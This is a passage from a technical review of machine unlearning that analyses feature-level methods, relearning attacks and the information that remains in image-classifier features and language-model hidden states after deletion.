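B and C now point in opposite directions, the widest angle two classes can have. With K classes, each retained mean gains μ_F/(K − 1), where μ_F is the forgotten class's mean, and the cosine between any two retained means changes from −1/(K − 1) to −1/(K − 2). With ten classes, the angle grows only from 96.4° to 97.2°.

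After the projection, the forgotten class A lies at the origin, but a linear probe can still classify every image of all three classes correctly. Suppose the probe scores each image 0.4 for A, y for B and −y for C, where y is the image's second coordinate. An image at the origin scores 0.4, 0 and 0, so the probe classifies it as A. An image of B scores 0.4, 0.87 and −0.87, so the probe classifies it as B. For an image of C, the last two scores are swapped, so the probe classifies it as C.

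A single flat boundary cannot do this, because the origin lies between B and C. The last-layer part of Jeon and colleagues' index depends on such a boundary, so it could indicate good forgetting when an ordinary probe with one score per class recovers everything. Real features vary around their means, so a real probe would do worse than this idealised one. Its success would depend on how tightly the forgotten images cluster and how many retained images lie near them.

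There is no reason to expect a retrained network to put an unfamiliar class at the exact centre. On CIFAR-10, Jeon and colleagues found the missing class scattered over the nine others. The projection is optimal for the geometry of the retained classes, which is a different goal from matching retrained features. This is consistent with Yong and colleagues' audit, in which POUR-P failed every diagnostic that used forgotten images.

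*FG-OrIU* (2026) imposes orthogonality on features and gradients to handle successive deletion requests. When a new head was trained on all the classes, networks unlearned with earlier methods regained 15% to 70% of their original performance, while recovery from FG-OrIU's features failed. A probe can usually recover a good deal from a retrained network, so complete failure suggests that FG-OrIU removes more than retraining does.

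### Compressing features with an added layer

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, leave the whole network as it was and insert a small trainable map m between the features and the head. Two losses train the map:

- On retain images, half the mean of |z − m(z)|², which keeps the features where they are.
- On forget images, half the mean of |zⱼ − m(z)|², where zⱼ runs over the features of a random batch from the full dataset.

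The second loss has a weight of 0.001. The paper derives both losses as upper bounds on mutual information, so low losses should mean that the new features keep the old features' information about the retain set but not the information about the forget set.

The forget loss is lowest when every forgotten image is mapped to the same point, z̄, the mean of all the features, rather than spread over the whole dataset. This is because the average of |zⱼ − m(z)|² over j equals |z̄ − m(z)|² plus a constant. Qin and colleagues' LoRA method has almost the same target, and so does the projection in a centred and fully collapsed network.

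Moving the class to that point need not destroy any information. In the three-class example, a map that changes the first coordinate x to (x − 1)/3 and leaves the second alone sends A to the centre and keeps B and C where they were, so it meets both aims exactly. Multiplying the new first coordinate by 3 and adding 1 undoes the change. A new linear head can include this step, so a probe would do as well on the new features as on the old ones. Almudévar and Ortega's bound avoids this problem by treating the map's output as noisy, with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The bound does not apply to a deployed map that adds no noise.

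The method works well when judged by its outputs. The table gives accuracy on test images after removing 1, 5 and 10 classes. The version without retain data replaces the retained images with the head's weight vectors, which point at the class means if the network has collapsed.

| Model | CIFAR-10, forget and retain (%) | CIFAR-100, forget and retain (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, forget and retain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
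| Retrained | 0.0, 94.1 | 1.1, 74.4 | 0.0, 59.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0, 93.1 | 9.9, 73.3 | 0.0, 48.9 |
| Added map | 1.9, 93.5 | 0.2, 73.4 | 0.6, 58.7 |
| Added map, no retain data | 4.0, 93.2 | 0.2, 69.3 | 0.5, 51.6 |

On Tiny-ImageNet the two versions ran 233 and 757 times as fast as retraining. They are this fast because the feature extractor never changes, which is also the method's main weakness. Almudévar and Ortega concede that the original features still encode the forget set and that anyone with the weights can read them. Deleting the added layer restores the original model. They propose the method only for models that users can reach only through an interface. If the features must change, they suggest training the whole network on the same losses.

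When the forgotten data were individual samples, even the outputs changed little. A membership attack scored 57.7% on the model that had unlearned a random tenth of CIFAR-10, compared with 58.0% on the original model and 54.2% on the retrained one.

Seo and colleagues turn their dimensional alignment score into a training loss that pushes forgotten features into the retain set's main directions. In the three-class example, B and C vary only along the second coordinate, so A's score starts at 0 and reaches 1 once its first coordinate is zero. The score is then the same wherever A lies along that line, so A could land on B or at (0, 3), which is far beyond B and easy to recognise. Pushing the score towards 1 also takes it above the level that retraining gives, which averaged 0.79 on CIFAR-10.

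### Tying the head to the features

Gao and colleagues found that unlearning turns the head's weight vector away from the forgotten class but leaves the features in place. To address this, they use a class-mean classifier, which sets each row of the head to the mean feature vector of its class. These means change with the features during training, so the head has no separate weights for unlearning to turn. Any of the usual unlearning losses can train the network.

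If the class means have equal lengths, such a head chooses the class whose mean is nearest. A class's own mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to its images, so the forgotten images cannot all be closer to the same other mean than to their own. To reach zero forget accuracy, they have to spread out over several retained classes, which collapsing them to a point would not achieve. In principle, this pushes the features towards the scattered arrangement of a retrained CIFAR-10 model.

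In practice, the existing losses often fail to achieve this. The table shows results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, averaged over the ten choices of class.

| Method | Forget accuracy at the output, class-mean head (%) | Probe, ordinary head (%) | Probe, class-mean head (%) | Retain accuracy, class-mean head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 80.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| SalUn | 78.1 | 92.6 | 84.7 | 94.3 |
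| NegGrad+ | 54.5 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 |
| SCRUB | 33.8 | 74.8 | 60.7 | 92.5 |
| UNSIR | 12.9 | 85.3 | 31.2 | 91.8 |

With random labels and a class-mean head, the model still classifies 81% of the forgotten class's images correctly. The same loss reduced this accuracy to 0% with an ordinary head, so the class-mean result shows how little the features had changed. Training on random labels requires the network to map each image to an arbitrary class, which may be very hard to learn without help from the head. An operator who needs to remove the class from the outputs could delete its row from the head, but this alone would not change the features.

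Gao and colleagues write that their versions consistently bring the probe's score well below the retrained model's. All five versions do so when a single CIFAR-100 class is removed. When a single CIFAR-10 class is removed, the retrained model scores 77.4%, and the random-label and SalUn versions score higher. Only the UNSIR version scores below the retrained model in all six experiments, and its retain accuracy is five points lower than the retrained model's when 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes are removed.

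### Erasure as a trace

Several of these methods remove more than retraining does by design, and the excess can itself reveal that unlearning took place. The clearest example is One-Point Contraction applied to individual samples. Jung and colleagues used it to make a model forget a random tenth of the training images in SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. The unlearned model classified only 7.5% of the forgotten digits correctly, compared with 92.6% of new digits. The retrained model classified 92.9% of the forgotten digits correctly.

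An attacker can exploit this without seeing the features. Suppose the attacker has equal numbers of forgotten and unseen digits, with their true labels, and guesses that an image was forgotten whenever the model misclassifies it. The guess is right about 93% of the time for the unlearned model and 50% for the retrained one. This forgetting, which Jung and colleagues describe as extremely successful, is worse than no unlearning for a person who wanted to withdraw a photograph quietly.

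In their class experiment, they used One-Point Contraction to forget three CIFAR-10 classes, then fitted a new head to the features. The head classified 33.3% of the forgotten training images correctly. They regard about 30% as chance, but a random guess among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. A head that gave every forgotten image the same forgotten label would score exactly one third. If the head did this, the features still show that an image belongs to one of the three forgotten classes, but not which one. The head was not using that label for everything, because it labelled 99.2% of the retained training images correctly.

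When only one class is forgotten, the forgotten group and the class are the same. For example, a face recogniser might have to forget one person. If unlearning maps every photograph of that person, including new ones, to a single point, anyone who can read the features can recognise the person by checking whether a picture is mapped to that point.

The point where the forgotten class's images land is a weaker trace of that class if other unfamiliar images land there too. This is plausible, because Jung and colleagues observed that networks give short feature vectors to unfamiliar inputs. One test is to compare the features of the forgotten class with those of a class that neither the original nor the unlearned model has seen. If the two classes overlap, the point only marks an image as unfamiliar, but if they separate, the method has replaced one way of recognising the forgotten class with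 another.

Dolgova and colleagues split the difference between two models' features into two directional terms and found that deleting data changes the features in both directions. Retraining therefore adds structure to the features as well as removing it, so a method that only removes structure from the original model will miss what the retrained model has gained.

Those who prefer erasure reject the retrained model as a target. Jung and colleagues aim for features that contain no information about the forgotten data, a stricter goal than imitating a retrained model. They keep training after forget accuracy has fallen below the retrained model's, as long as accuracy on the retained classes does not drop. Their best argument is that if a simple linear map can restore 70% accuracy on classes the retrained model never trained on, a model that imitates it will have the same weakness. *ESC* similarly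 counts whatever a probe recovers as knowledge that the method has failed to remove.

A visible trace of unlearning also matters less when an operator removes a whole class, because the label is already missing from the model's list of outputs. An operator who removes a dangerous category may also be willing to disclose it. Secrecy matters when the forget set identifies people, as with withdrawn photographs or a face recogniser. In those cases, matching a retrained model is safer, because a method that goes further than retraining can harm the people it should protect.

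Even where erasure is the right goal, mapping the forgotten class to a single point is a doubtful way to achieve it, because the class should become hard to distinguish from the others and a separate cluster is easy to identify. Spreading its images through the retained clusters serves both goals better. COLA and the class-mean head try to do this, but neither does it reliably.

Few of these methods have been compared under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues' ImageNet experiment compares COLA with Erase at the Core directly, and which one does better depends on whether they are judged by the index or the bird test. The closest thing to a second comparison comes from two experiments that each removed three CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18. On test images of the forgotten classes, a new head scored 31.6% after One-Point Contraction and 72.4% on Jung and colleagues' retrained model. Gao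 and colleagues' probe scored 28.7% after UNSIR with a class-mean head and 67.3% on their retrained model. Both methods fall about 40 points below retraining, though with different probes and perhaps different classes. On the retained classes, UNSIR was 1.8 points less accurate than its retrained model, while One-Point Contraction was 1.4 points more accurate than its own.

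## What feature differences do when training continues

If two models differ only in ways that their heads ignore, their predictions agree as long as neither is trained further. But people often train models further to adapt them to another task, add new data, or unlearn more data after a new deletion request. Someone with the weights may also attempt relearning, which means training the unlearned model on a little of the forgotten data to restore the old behaviour. All this training starts from the features the model has after unlearning.

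### One gradient step on the head

Dolgova and colleagues worked out what happens to the agreement after a single step. Suppose a retrained and an unlearned model give the same scores on a set of images. Let K be the retrained model's Gram matrix, with entries Kᵢⱼ = h(xᵢ)·h(xⱼ), and let L be the unlearned model's. Freeze both feature extractors and take one gradient step of size η on each head, using a single image xᵢ and its label:

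1. The loss depends only on the scores, which are equal. Its gradient with respect to the scores, gᵢ, is therefore the same in both models. For cross-entropy it is the predicted probabilities minus the target.
2. The step changes each head from W to W − η gᵢ h(xᵢ)ᵀ. The offsets change by the same amount in both models, so they cancel in the comparison.
3. The scores of any other image xⱼ change by −η gᵢ (h(xᵢ)·h(xⱼ)), which is −η gᵢ Kᵢⱼ in the retrained model and −η gᵢ Lᵢⱼ in the unlearned one.
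4. The scores started out equal, so they now differ by −η gᵢ (Kᵢⱼ − Lᵢⱼ).

Now repeat the step for every image xᵢ, starting from the same heads each time, and let Dᵢⱼ be the gap that opens in the scores of xⱼ. Squaring and adding up gives

Σ |Dᵢⱼ|² / (η² |gᵢ|²) = Σ (Kᵢⱼ − Lᵢⱼ)², with both sums over all pairs i, j.

The two models still agree after every such step only if their Gram matrices are equal, which is the definition of feature agreement. If the matrices are equal, the models also agree after any number of further steps on those images, because each step depends only on the current scores and the Gram matrix.

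In the two-coordinate example, the forgotten sample has features (0.2, 0) in the retrained model and (0.2, 1) in the unlearned one. The inner product of its features with themselves is 0.04 in the retrained model and 1.04 in the unlearned one, so a step on that sample moves its score 26 times as far in the unlearned model. With a step size of 0.5 and a gradient of −1, the head changes from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0) in the retrained model and to (1.1, 0.5) in the unlearned one. The forgotten sample's score rises from 0.2 to 0.22 in the retrained model and to 0.72 in the unlearned one. The unseen sample scores 0.22 in both, so anyone who sees the unlearned model's outputs can now tell the two samples apart.

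Training on the unseen sample instead would not reveal the difference, because that sample's second coordinate is zero. The step would raise all the scores by 0.02, and the two models would still agree. Whether a hidden difference appears therefore depends on the new training data. Relearning is especially likely to expose it because it can produce much larger gradients. If a model gives a forgotten image's old class a probability near zero and somebody trains it on that label again, the gradient gᵢ has a length of at least about 1. For a retained image that the model already classifies with 99.9% confidence, the length is roughly a thousandth of that.

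Dolgova and colleagues usually work with centred Gram matrices, and the difference between these matrices gives only a lower bound on the divergence. In the example, the sum of squared differences is 1 for the ordinary matrices and 0.25 for the centred ones, so a small centred difference doesn't guarantee that the models won't diverge.

They also consider an unlearned model and a retrained one that share a head and whose features differ by a vector in the head's null space. Grant and colleagues would call this difference harmless to the head's computation. After a training step on an image x, it remains harmless only if it is perpendicular to the unlearned model's features for x. If the features of 513 inputs span all 512 dimensions, a difference that stays harmless after a step on each input must be zero. Dolgova and colleagues prove that such inputs exist for a broad class of simple feed-forward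 networks.

That proof allows any input, including ones that look nothing like a photograph. It does not cover ResNet-18, which has skip connections and ordinary ReLU units. In a fully collapsed ten-class network, the training images' features span at most ten directions, so a difference in any of the 502 or more other directions could remain after every training step on those images. The one-step result also applies only to plain gradient descent on a linear head, and only when the models' scores are exactly equal beforehand. Within those limits, it answers the objection that a null-space difference cannot matter.

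### Deletion can add a feature

Dolgova and colleagues built a small example showing that forgetting is not always a matter of subtracting from the original model's features whatever came from the forget set. Each input has three numbers, s, z₁ and z₂, and a label y of 1 or −1. The first number is a shortcut, s = cy, which reveals the label on every example. The other two have random signs and carry information about the label only through their product. This is the classic XOR problem, where the answer depends on whether two signs agree.

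The forget set makes up a fraction ε of the data. The product z₁z₂ equals εy on retained examples and −(1 − ε)y on forgotten ones. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.01y on 99% of the data and −0.99y on the remaining 1%. The average of y × z₁z₂ over the full dataset is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so the two groups cancel exactly. The network is

f = as + ½(u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² − ½(v₁z₁ + v₂z₂)²,

trained with logistic loss by gradient flow from a = 0 and u = v = (δ, 0), where δ is small and positive. The difference of squares lets it compute the product. For example, u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) give 2z₁z₂.

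On the full data, the cancellation keeps u and v exactly where they started while a grows, so the network uses only the shortcut. Without the forget set, nothing cancels the XOR signal. The shortcut weight and the XOR term then grow together, but the XOR term grows exponentially as the shortcut weight grows linearly, and it eventually dominates. Let λₛ and λₓ be the strengths of the two features, meaning the variance of the network's features along the shortcut and XOR directions. The theorems give these long-run results:

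| Procedure | λₛ/λₓ |
|---|---|
| Training on all the data | Infinite, since λₓ stays at 0 |
| Retraining | Tends to 0 |
| Random labels, with or without fine-tuning on the retain set | Tends to (1 − ε)/(2ε), or 49.5 when ε = 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | Reaches the retrained model's ratio, but can take almost as long as retraining |

Random labelling fails because its target is an even chance of either label on forgotten examples. The XOR term grows only until it cancels the shortcut on those examples, and then the loss stops changing the network's outputs on them. At least in this small network, a forget loss with a finite target stops changing the balance of features too early, as the gradients in real classifiers suggested it might.

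Gradient ascent is slow for another reason. The original network is very confident, which makes the logistic gradient tiny. With c = 1, training the shortcut weight up to 10 takes about 22,000 units of time, and 63% of that is spent going from 9 to 10. Ascent starts at 10 and retraces the path at nearly the same speed. If δ is small enough or c is large enough, the time ascent needs can come arbitrarily close to the time for retraining. These times assume a fixed learning rate, and an operator could shorten them by taking larger steps.

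The example proves that methods that only remove or weaken the original network's features, such as the projection of Le and colleagues, cannot always match retraining. The retrained network depends on a feature that has zero strength in the original, so projecting out the shortcut would leave the original with nothing to predict from.

It is a weaker argument about what output tests miss. The retrained network is confidently wrong on forgotten examples, where the XOR signal is reversed, while random labelling leaves the probabilities near one half, so comparing outputs on the forget set would expose that failure immediately. The "arbitrarily small" deletion is also less surprising than it sounds, because when ε is 0.01, each forgotten example's product is 99 times as large as a retained example's.

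### Measuring missing and extra features

To look for the same effect in real networks, Dolgova and colleagues needed a measure that separates features the unlearned model lacks from features it should have lost. CKA combines the two in one score. They start from a definition of a feature in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023), which relies on principal components, the directions along which a model's features vary most. A component assigns one number to each image, so it is a pattern across the images, and its strength is the variance it accounts for. The directional feature discrepancy then takes five steps:

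1. Run the same images through 20 retrained models with different random seeds and take the strongest components of each.
2. Group the components whose patterns correlate across models. Each group counts as one feature, with an average pattern and an average strength w.
3. For each feature, find the highest correlation ρ, ignoring sign, between its pattern and any component of any of the 20 unlearned models.
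4. Turn ρ into a penalty d = √(1 − min(1, ρ/γ)²), where γ is the correlation that counts as a full match.
5. Compute D = √(Σ w²d²) / √(Σ w²), summing over the features.

D is 0 if every retrained feature has a full match and 1 if none has any match. Suppose two retrained features have strengths 4 and 3, and γ is 0.8. The unlearned models match the stronger one at 0.8, so its penalty is 0. They match the weaker one at only 0.48, so ρ/γ is 0.6, the penalty is 0.8, and D is 2.4/5 = 0.48. Swapping the two groups of models measures the unlearned models' features that retraining doesn't produce, and a two-sided version combines both measurements.

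The measure is lenient in two ways. It requires just one good match among 20 unlearned models, although an operator deploys only one of them. It also ignores a feature's strength once the feature is matched, even though the one-step result depends on both strength and direction. When Dolgova and colleagues checked the strengths separately, several methods had matched features with quite the wrong strength, and the error was sometimes larger on forgotten images.

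### Eight methods on a small transformer

The main experiment used ViT-Tiny, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 for 50 epochs. Dolgova and colleagues removed one class from each of the dataset's 20 groups of related classes, or 20% of the training data, and applied eight unlearning methods. They trained 20 seeds for each set of models and averaged the feature measurements over three sets. Most methods brought forget accuracy close to zero.

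To test how well each model's features served a later task, they froze the features and trained a new linear head on Flowers-102, a dataset of flower images. Of the methods in the table, influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have changed without the forget set, and AMUN trains on adversarial examples. LTD is an earlier method by Dolgova and Stich, and "Representation Unlearning" is Almudévar and Ortega's method. The discrepancy measures how much of the retrained models' features is missing from a model's features on the flower images.

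| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Missing features, D | Flowers-102 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.000 | 90.3 |
| Original | – | – | 0.049 | 89.7 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.050 | 89.7 |
| Representation Unlearning | 2.8 | 100.0 | 0.079 | 85.6 |
| LTD | 0.0 | 97.4 | 0.099 | 85.5 |
| SalUn | 0.9 | 94.9 | 0.134 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3 | 94.1 | 0.139 | 79.6 |
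| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 97.2 | 0.144 | 84.4 |
| AMUN | 2.1 | 93.7 | 0.151 | 78.0 |
| Random labels | 0.4 | 93.3 | 0.160 | 75.5 |

Accuracy on flowers falls steadily as the discrepancy rises, except with NegGrad+. SalUn scores ten points lower than retraining, and random labelling fifteen points lower, though both had produced almost complete forgetting at the output. The pattern is the same on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

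However, the original model does as well on flowers as the retrained one. Its features were already good enough for this task, and unlearning damaged them. The shortcut-and-XOR theorem therefore does not explain the unlearned models' lower accuracy on flowers, because they did not need features that only deletion could produce.

The damage was partly visible in output tests. Retain accuracy alone ranks the eight methods in the same order as their accuracy on flowers, except for one tie, and it ranks NegGrad+ correctly, which the feature discrepancy does not. The discrepancy adds information only by separating the tied methods. Influence unlearning and Representation Unlearning both keep 100% retain accuracy, but Representation Unlearning is four points worse on flowers and has the larger discrepancy.

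### Relearning from half of the forgotten images

Another test by Dolgova and colleagues gives stronger evidence of a hidden difference. They froze the features again and trained a new head on the retain set plus half the forgotten images, then measured its accuracy on the whole forget set. Methods whose features on forgotten images were further from those of the retrained models, by the two-sided measure, also differed more from the retrained models in accuracy after relearning.

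Of the eight methods, Representation Unlearning came closest on average to the retrained model on the three standard accuracies, within about one percentage point. But its features had the largest discrepancy on the forget set, and after partial relearning its accuracy was among the furthest from the retrained model's.

Influence unlearning formed a separate group with the original model. Its features were so close to the original's that the forgotten classes came back easily. The deviations for AMUN and SalUn had opposite signs, so a difference in features can make relearning either easier or harder than it would be after retraining.

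With a new head trained on the retain set alone, every method had a forget accuracy of 0%, including influence unlearning, which had previously scored 100%. A head doesn't learn to predict a label it never trains on, so in class forgetting the hidden difference shows only once the training data includes the forgotten label again. Sample forgetting is less secure. *Source-Free Class Relearning* cites work by Siddiqui and colleagues that reversed the unlearning of individual examples by fine-tuning on retained data only, and Xiao and colleagues exposed forgotten samples in a similar way.

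### Putting the missing features back

Correlations across eight methods cannot show that the mismatch causes the later behaviour, so Dolgova and colleagues edited the features directly. They paired each unlearned model with the retrained model of the same seed and used two operations:

- Injection takes a component that the retrained model has and the unlearned one lacks, and adds its values as an extra coordinate of the unlearned model's features.
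- Ablation subtracts a component that the unlearned model has and the retrained one lacks.

They applied these edits in four stages, correcting about another quarter of the measured discrepancy each time, and trained a new head after each stage. With SalUn, injection recovered most of the lost accuracy on both flowers and pets. In the partial relearning test, combining the two operations brought the model much closer to retraining. LTD, AMUN and NegGrad+ also moved closer to retraining. The relearning results held on forgotten images that were not used to choose the edits.

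The control for the transfer tests injected the same number of random components, which gave no comparable benefit. This control is weaker than it looks, because each random component is a weighted sum of the unlearned model's own features. A linear head can already form any such sum, so the random components add no new information, while a retrained component adds information from another network. The comparison therefore shows that useful information helps a classifier, which is not surprising. Injecting components from the original model would be a better control, because that model transfers to flowers as well as the retrained model does. If those components helped just as much, there would be nothing special about the features that retraining selects.

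The control for relearning is more informative. It keeps the same ablations and replaces only the injected components with random ones. For SalUn, the random version also improved the match with retraining, though by less than the targeted version, which suggests that removing extra features and restoring missing ones both contributed. For AMUN, the random version made the match worse while the targeted version improved it, which is the best evidence here that restoring the right features matters.

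Dolgova and colleagues repeated the comparisons in three other settings. The setting closest to their theory used ResNet-56 and a forget set chosen by colour. They removed pictures of sea animals with blue borders and plants with green borders from 20 CIFAR-100 classes, which amounted to 4.64% of the training images. Methods again ended up at very different distances from the original and retrained models' features, and editing SalUn's features again moved its behaviour towards that of the retrained model. With ViT-Tiny on SVHN house numbers, most methods stayed near the original model's features, and the differences between methods were too small to rank them.

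### Relearning from five images

Yong and colleagues ran a more realistic attack. They took models that had unlearned a CIFAR-10 class, fine-tuned them on five images of that class, and counted the epochs until accuracy on the class's test images reached 90%. The last two columns of the table come from their feature audit and their linear probe.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Retain accuracy at recovery (%) | CKA with retrained models, forget images | Probe on forgotten class (%) |
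|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.9–57.7 | 0.80 | 45.1 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.1–82.6 | 0.60 | 70.2 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.8–78.0 | 0.63 | 70.2 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 | 0.52 | 46.0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – | 0.09 | 74.7 |

Models unlearned with SSD and POUR-D relearned the class sooner than any retrained model and kept far more of their accuracy on the other classes. The attacker used the same number of images each time, so something in the unlearned models must have made relearning easier. For these two methods, then, hidden differences are harmful in practice as well as in theory.

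Three runs per method are few, but the ranges don't overlap. If SSD's runs and the retrained models were equally fast on average, with the same spread, the chance that SSD's three runs would be the fastest of the thirteen is 1 in 286. The chance that POUR-D's runs would take the two fastest places is 1 in 26. Both figures assume independent runs, so they overstate the evidence if the runs shared an original model or the same five images.

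SCRUB's apparent recovery in four or five epochs probably came from labelling nearly every image as the forgotten class, since its accuracy on the retained classes was 0%. A model can get high accuracy on the forgotten class this way without recognising anything. The one-step result suggests a possible cause. If all images share a large common component in their features, every inner product between them is large, and a step on five forgotten images raises the forgotten class's score for every image. SCRUB's large shift in the average features of retained images makes such a component plausible, but nobody has tested this explanation. The retrained models also lost about half their accuracy on the other classes, so even their 44 to 48 epochs partly measure how long it takes to overpredict one class.

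Amnesiac, an early method by Graves and colleagues, is an exception. Its features are by far the furthest from retraining in the table, and a probe finds the forgotten class in them more easily than in SSD's or POUR-D's. Yet the attack never recovered the class in three attempts. Yong and colleagues do not say how many epochs they allowed, so recovery may only have been slow. The probe also trains on 5,000 images of the class and the attack on only five, which may explain part of the difference.

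The other methods do not follow a clear order either. SSD and POUR-D have the same probe score, and POUR-D is slightly closer to retraining by CKA, but POUR-D relearned in about half the time. A large distance from retrained features therefore means that relearning may go differently, but it does not predict how fast relearning will go or in which direction.

The speed of relearning also depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while the first step of Adam, a common alternative, moves every weight that has a gradient by about the same amount. In the two-coordinate example, Adam's first step would move the forgotten sample's score six times as far in the unlearned model as in the retrained one, compared with 26 times under plain gradient descent. If unlearning had instead shrunk the telltale coordinate from 1 to 0.001, that coordinate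 would add only a millionth of the step size to the movement under plain gradient descent, but a thousandth under Adam. A method that only weakens a feature can therefore look safe under plain gradient descent but much less safe under Adam.

Experiments on other kinds of model also suggest that a failed relearning attack means little until somebody has tried other optimisers and learning rates. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a method designed to slow relearning under gradient descent, but on the image generator Stable Diffusion it was about as vulnerable as existing methods when the attacker used Adam. In a test on language models in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, including the one trained only on retained data.

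### Relearning without any images

Relearning does not always need data. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri assume an attacker who has the unlearned model and knows which class it forgot, but has no images and no copy of the original. Their audit trains the head on invented feature vectors:

1. Draw random vectors from a normal distribution in feature space and pass them through the head, until there are enough for each retained class.
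2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the head classifies most confidently, with their labels.
3. Take the vectors it classifies least confidently and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Freeze the feature extractor and train the head on both sets.

The reasoning is similar to that for the one-step result. A training step on an invented vector changes a real image's scores in proportion to the inner product of that vector and the image's features. If the relabelled vectors point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the forgotten class's real features, the step raises that class's score on real images, even if the vectors don't otherwise resemble real features.

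The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy after the audit on test images of the single forgotten class, averaged over the choice of class. DELETE is a distillation method.

| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 23.1 | 69.3 | 30.6 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| Random labels | 71.6 | 81.9 | 49.6 |
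| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |
| Incompetent teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the audit restored the forgotten class almost completely after unlearning with DELETE or the incompetent teacher. Accuracy on the retained classes fell by about four percentage points, compared with about three for the retrained model. The audit did better than an existing attack that uses five real images of the class, which recovered 75.9% after DELETE and 10.5% from the retrained model.

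Random vectors can teach a retrained model to recognise a third of the images in a class it has never seen, probably because networks are less confident about unfamiliar images. Dehghani and colleagues confirmed this lower confidence for the forgotten class. A head that learns to label uncertain cases "aeroplane" will get many aeroplanes right. It would presumably give the same label to any other unfamiliar object, so part of what the audit detects is that the images are unfamiliar, rather than knowledge of the class.

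Dehghani and colleagues handle this by subtracting the retrained model's result for the same class. They score relearning with the harmonic mean of the gain in accuracy on the forgotten class and 1 minus the loss in accuracy on the retained classes. They then report each method's largest excess over retraining among the classes tested. This suits a worst-case audit, but it exaggerates how often unlearned models are easier to relearn than retrained ones, because the largest of several noisy differences tends to be positive. On Tiny-ImageNet, all ten methods have a positive largest excess, although eight recovered less accuracy on average than the retrained model did. On each of the other two datasets, eight methods recovered more than the retrained model on average, so the evidence of residual information is much stronger there.

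The results also change when a model forgets several classes. With five CIFAR-100 classes removed, the audit recovered nothing from the retrained model, SCRUB or DELETE, but 52.2% from SalUn, which had scored below the retrained model when only one class was removed. With several classes, the audit also involves guessing which invented vector belongs to which forgotten class, and Dehghani and colleagues consider this version more fragile. With ten classes removed, it recovered 16.5% from DELETE, so recovering nothing with five did not prove that DELETE had removed the information.

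## Hidden states of language models after unlearning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. At every position, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a vector of activations. The last layer's hidden state corresponds to an image classifier's features, and the head turns it into one score for each possible next token.

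The content to forget is usually a fact or a passage. Unlike a class, it has no row of its own in the head, and the tokens that express it also occur in countless harmless sentences. Developers can rarely retrain a large model for comparison, because pretraining costs too much. Much of the research therefore relies on three benchmarks. TOFU contains questions and answers about invented authors, which a model learns by fine-tuning and then has to forget in part. Retraining for comparison is quick here, because no pretrained model knows the invented authors and only the fine-tuning has to be repeated without some of them. MUSE tests whether a model still reproduces passages from news articles and books or knows the facts in them. WMDP has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, which serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

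### Information that the head ignores

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, restate the null-space argument for language models in terms of information. Let C be the text so far, R the final hidden state, and Z the next token, which the model samples from softmax(WR + b). Let S be the sensitive content of the correct answer. They choose a direction v of length 1 and write the hidden state as

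R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ.

Here r₀ is the average hidden state, μ_S is the average position along v for content S, ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is the part perpendicular to v. The direction v is ε-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes all token scores by the same amount, to within ε. Softmax cancels the shared change, so only the small remainder can affect the probabilities.

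Suppose ζ is normally distributed noise with variance τ², and neither ζ nor ξ depends on S. The theorem then gives two bounds:

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²),

information about S in the sampled token ≤ ε² × variance of μ_S.

N is the entropy power, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. The first bound comes from projecting R onto v, which leaves a signal μ_S plus noise ζ. The second bound starts from the scores for two contents s and s′, which differ by at most ε|μ_s − μ_s′| after softmax cancels the shared part. A change of at most η in every score produces a KL divergence of at most η²/2, and averaging over pairs of contents gives the bound.

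If μ_S has variance 9, the noise has variance 1, and ε is 0.01, then the hidden state holds at least 1.66 bits about S, while one sampled token reveals at most 0.0013 bits. Unlearning can lower the second figure by changing the head, without changing the first, which depends on the layers below the head.

In the published version, Reisizadeh and colleagues state the second bound for the information that remains once C is known. That quantity is zero for every model, including the original one that answers every question correctly, because C determines the hidden state and the model samples Z from the hidden state alone. Leaving C out of the bound solves the problem, and the same proof still works. The first bound guarantees nothing if S takes only a few values, such as the possible answers to a question, because N(μ_S) is then zero, even though the hidden state may still reveal S perfectly.

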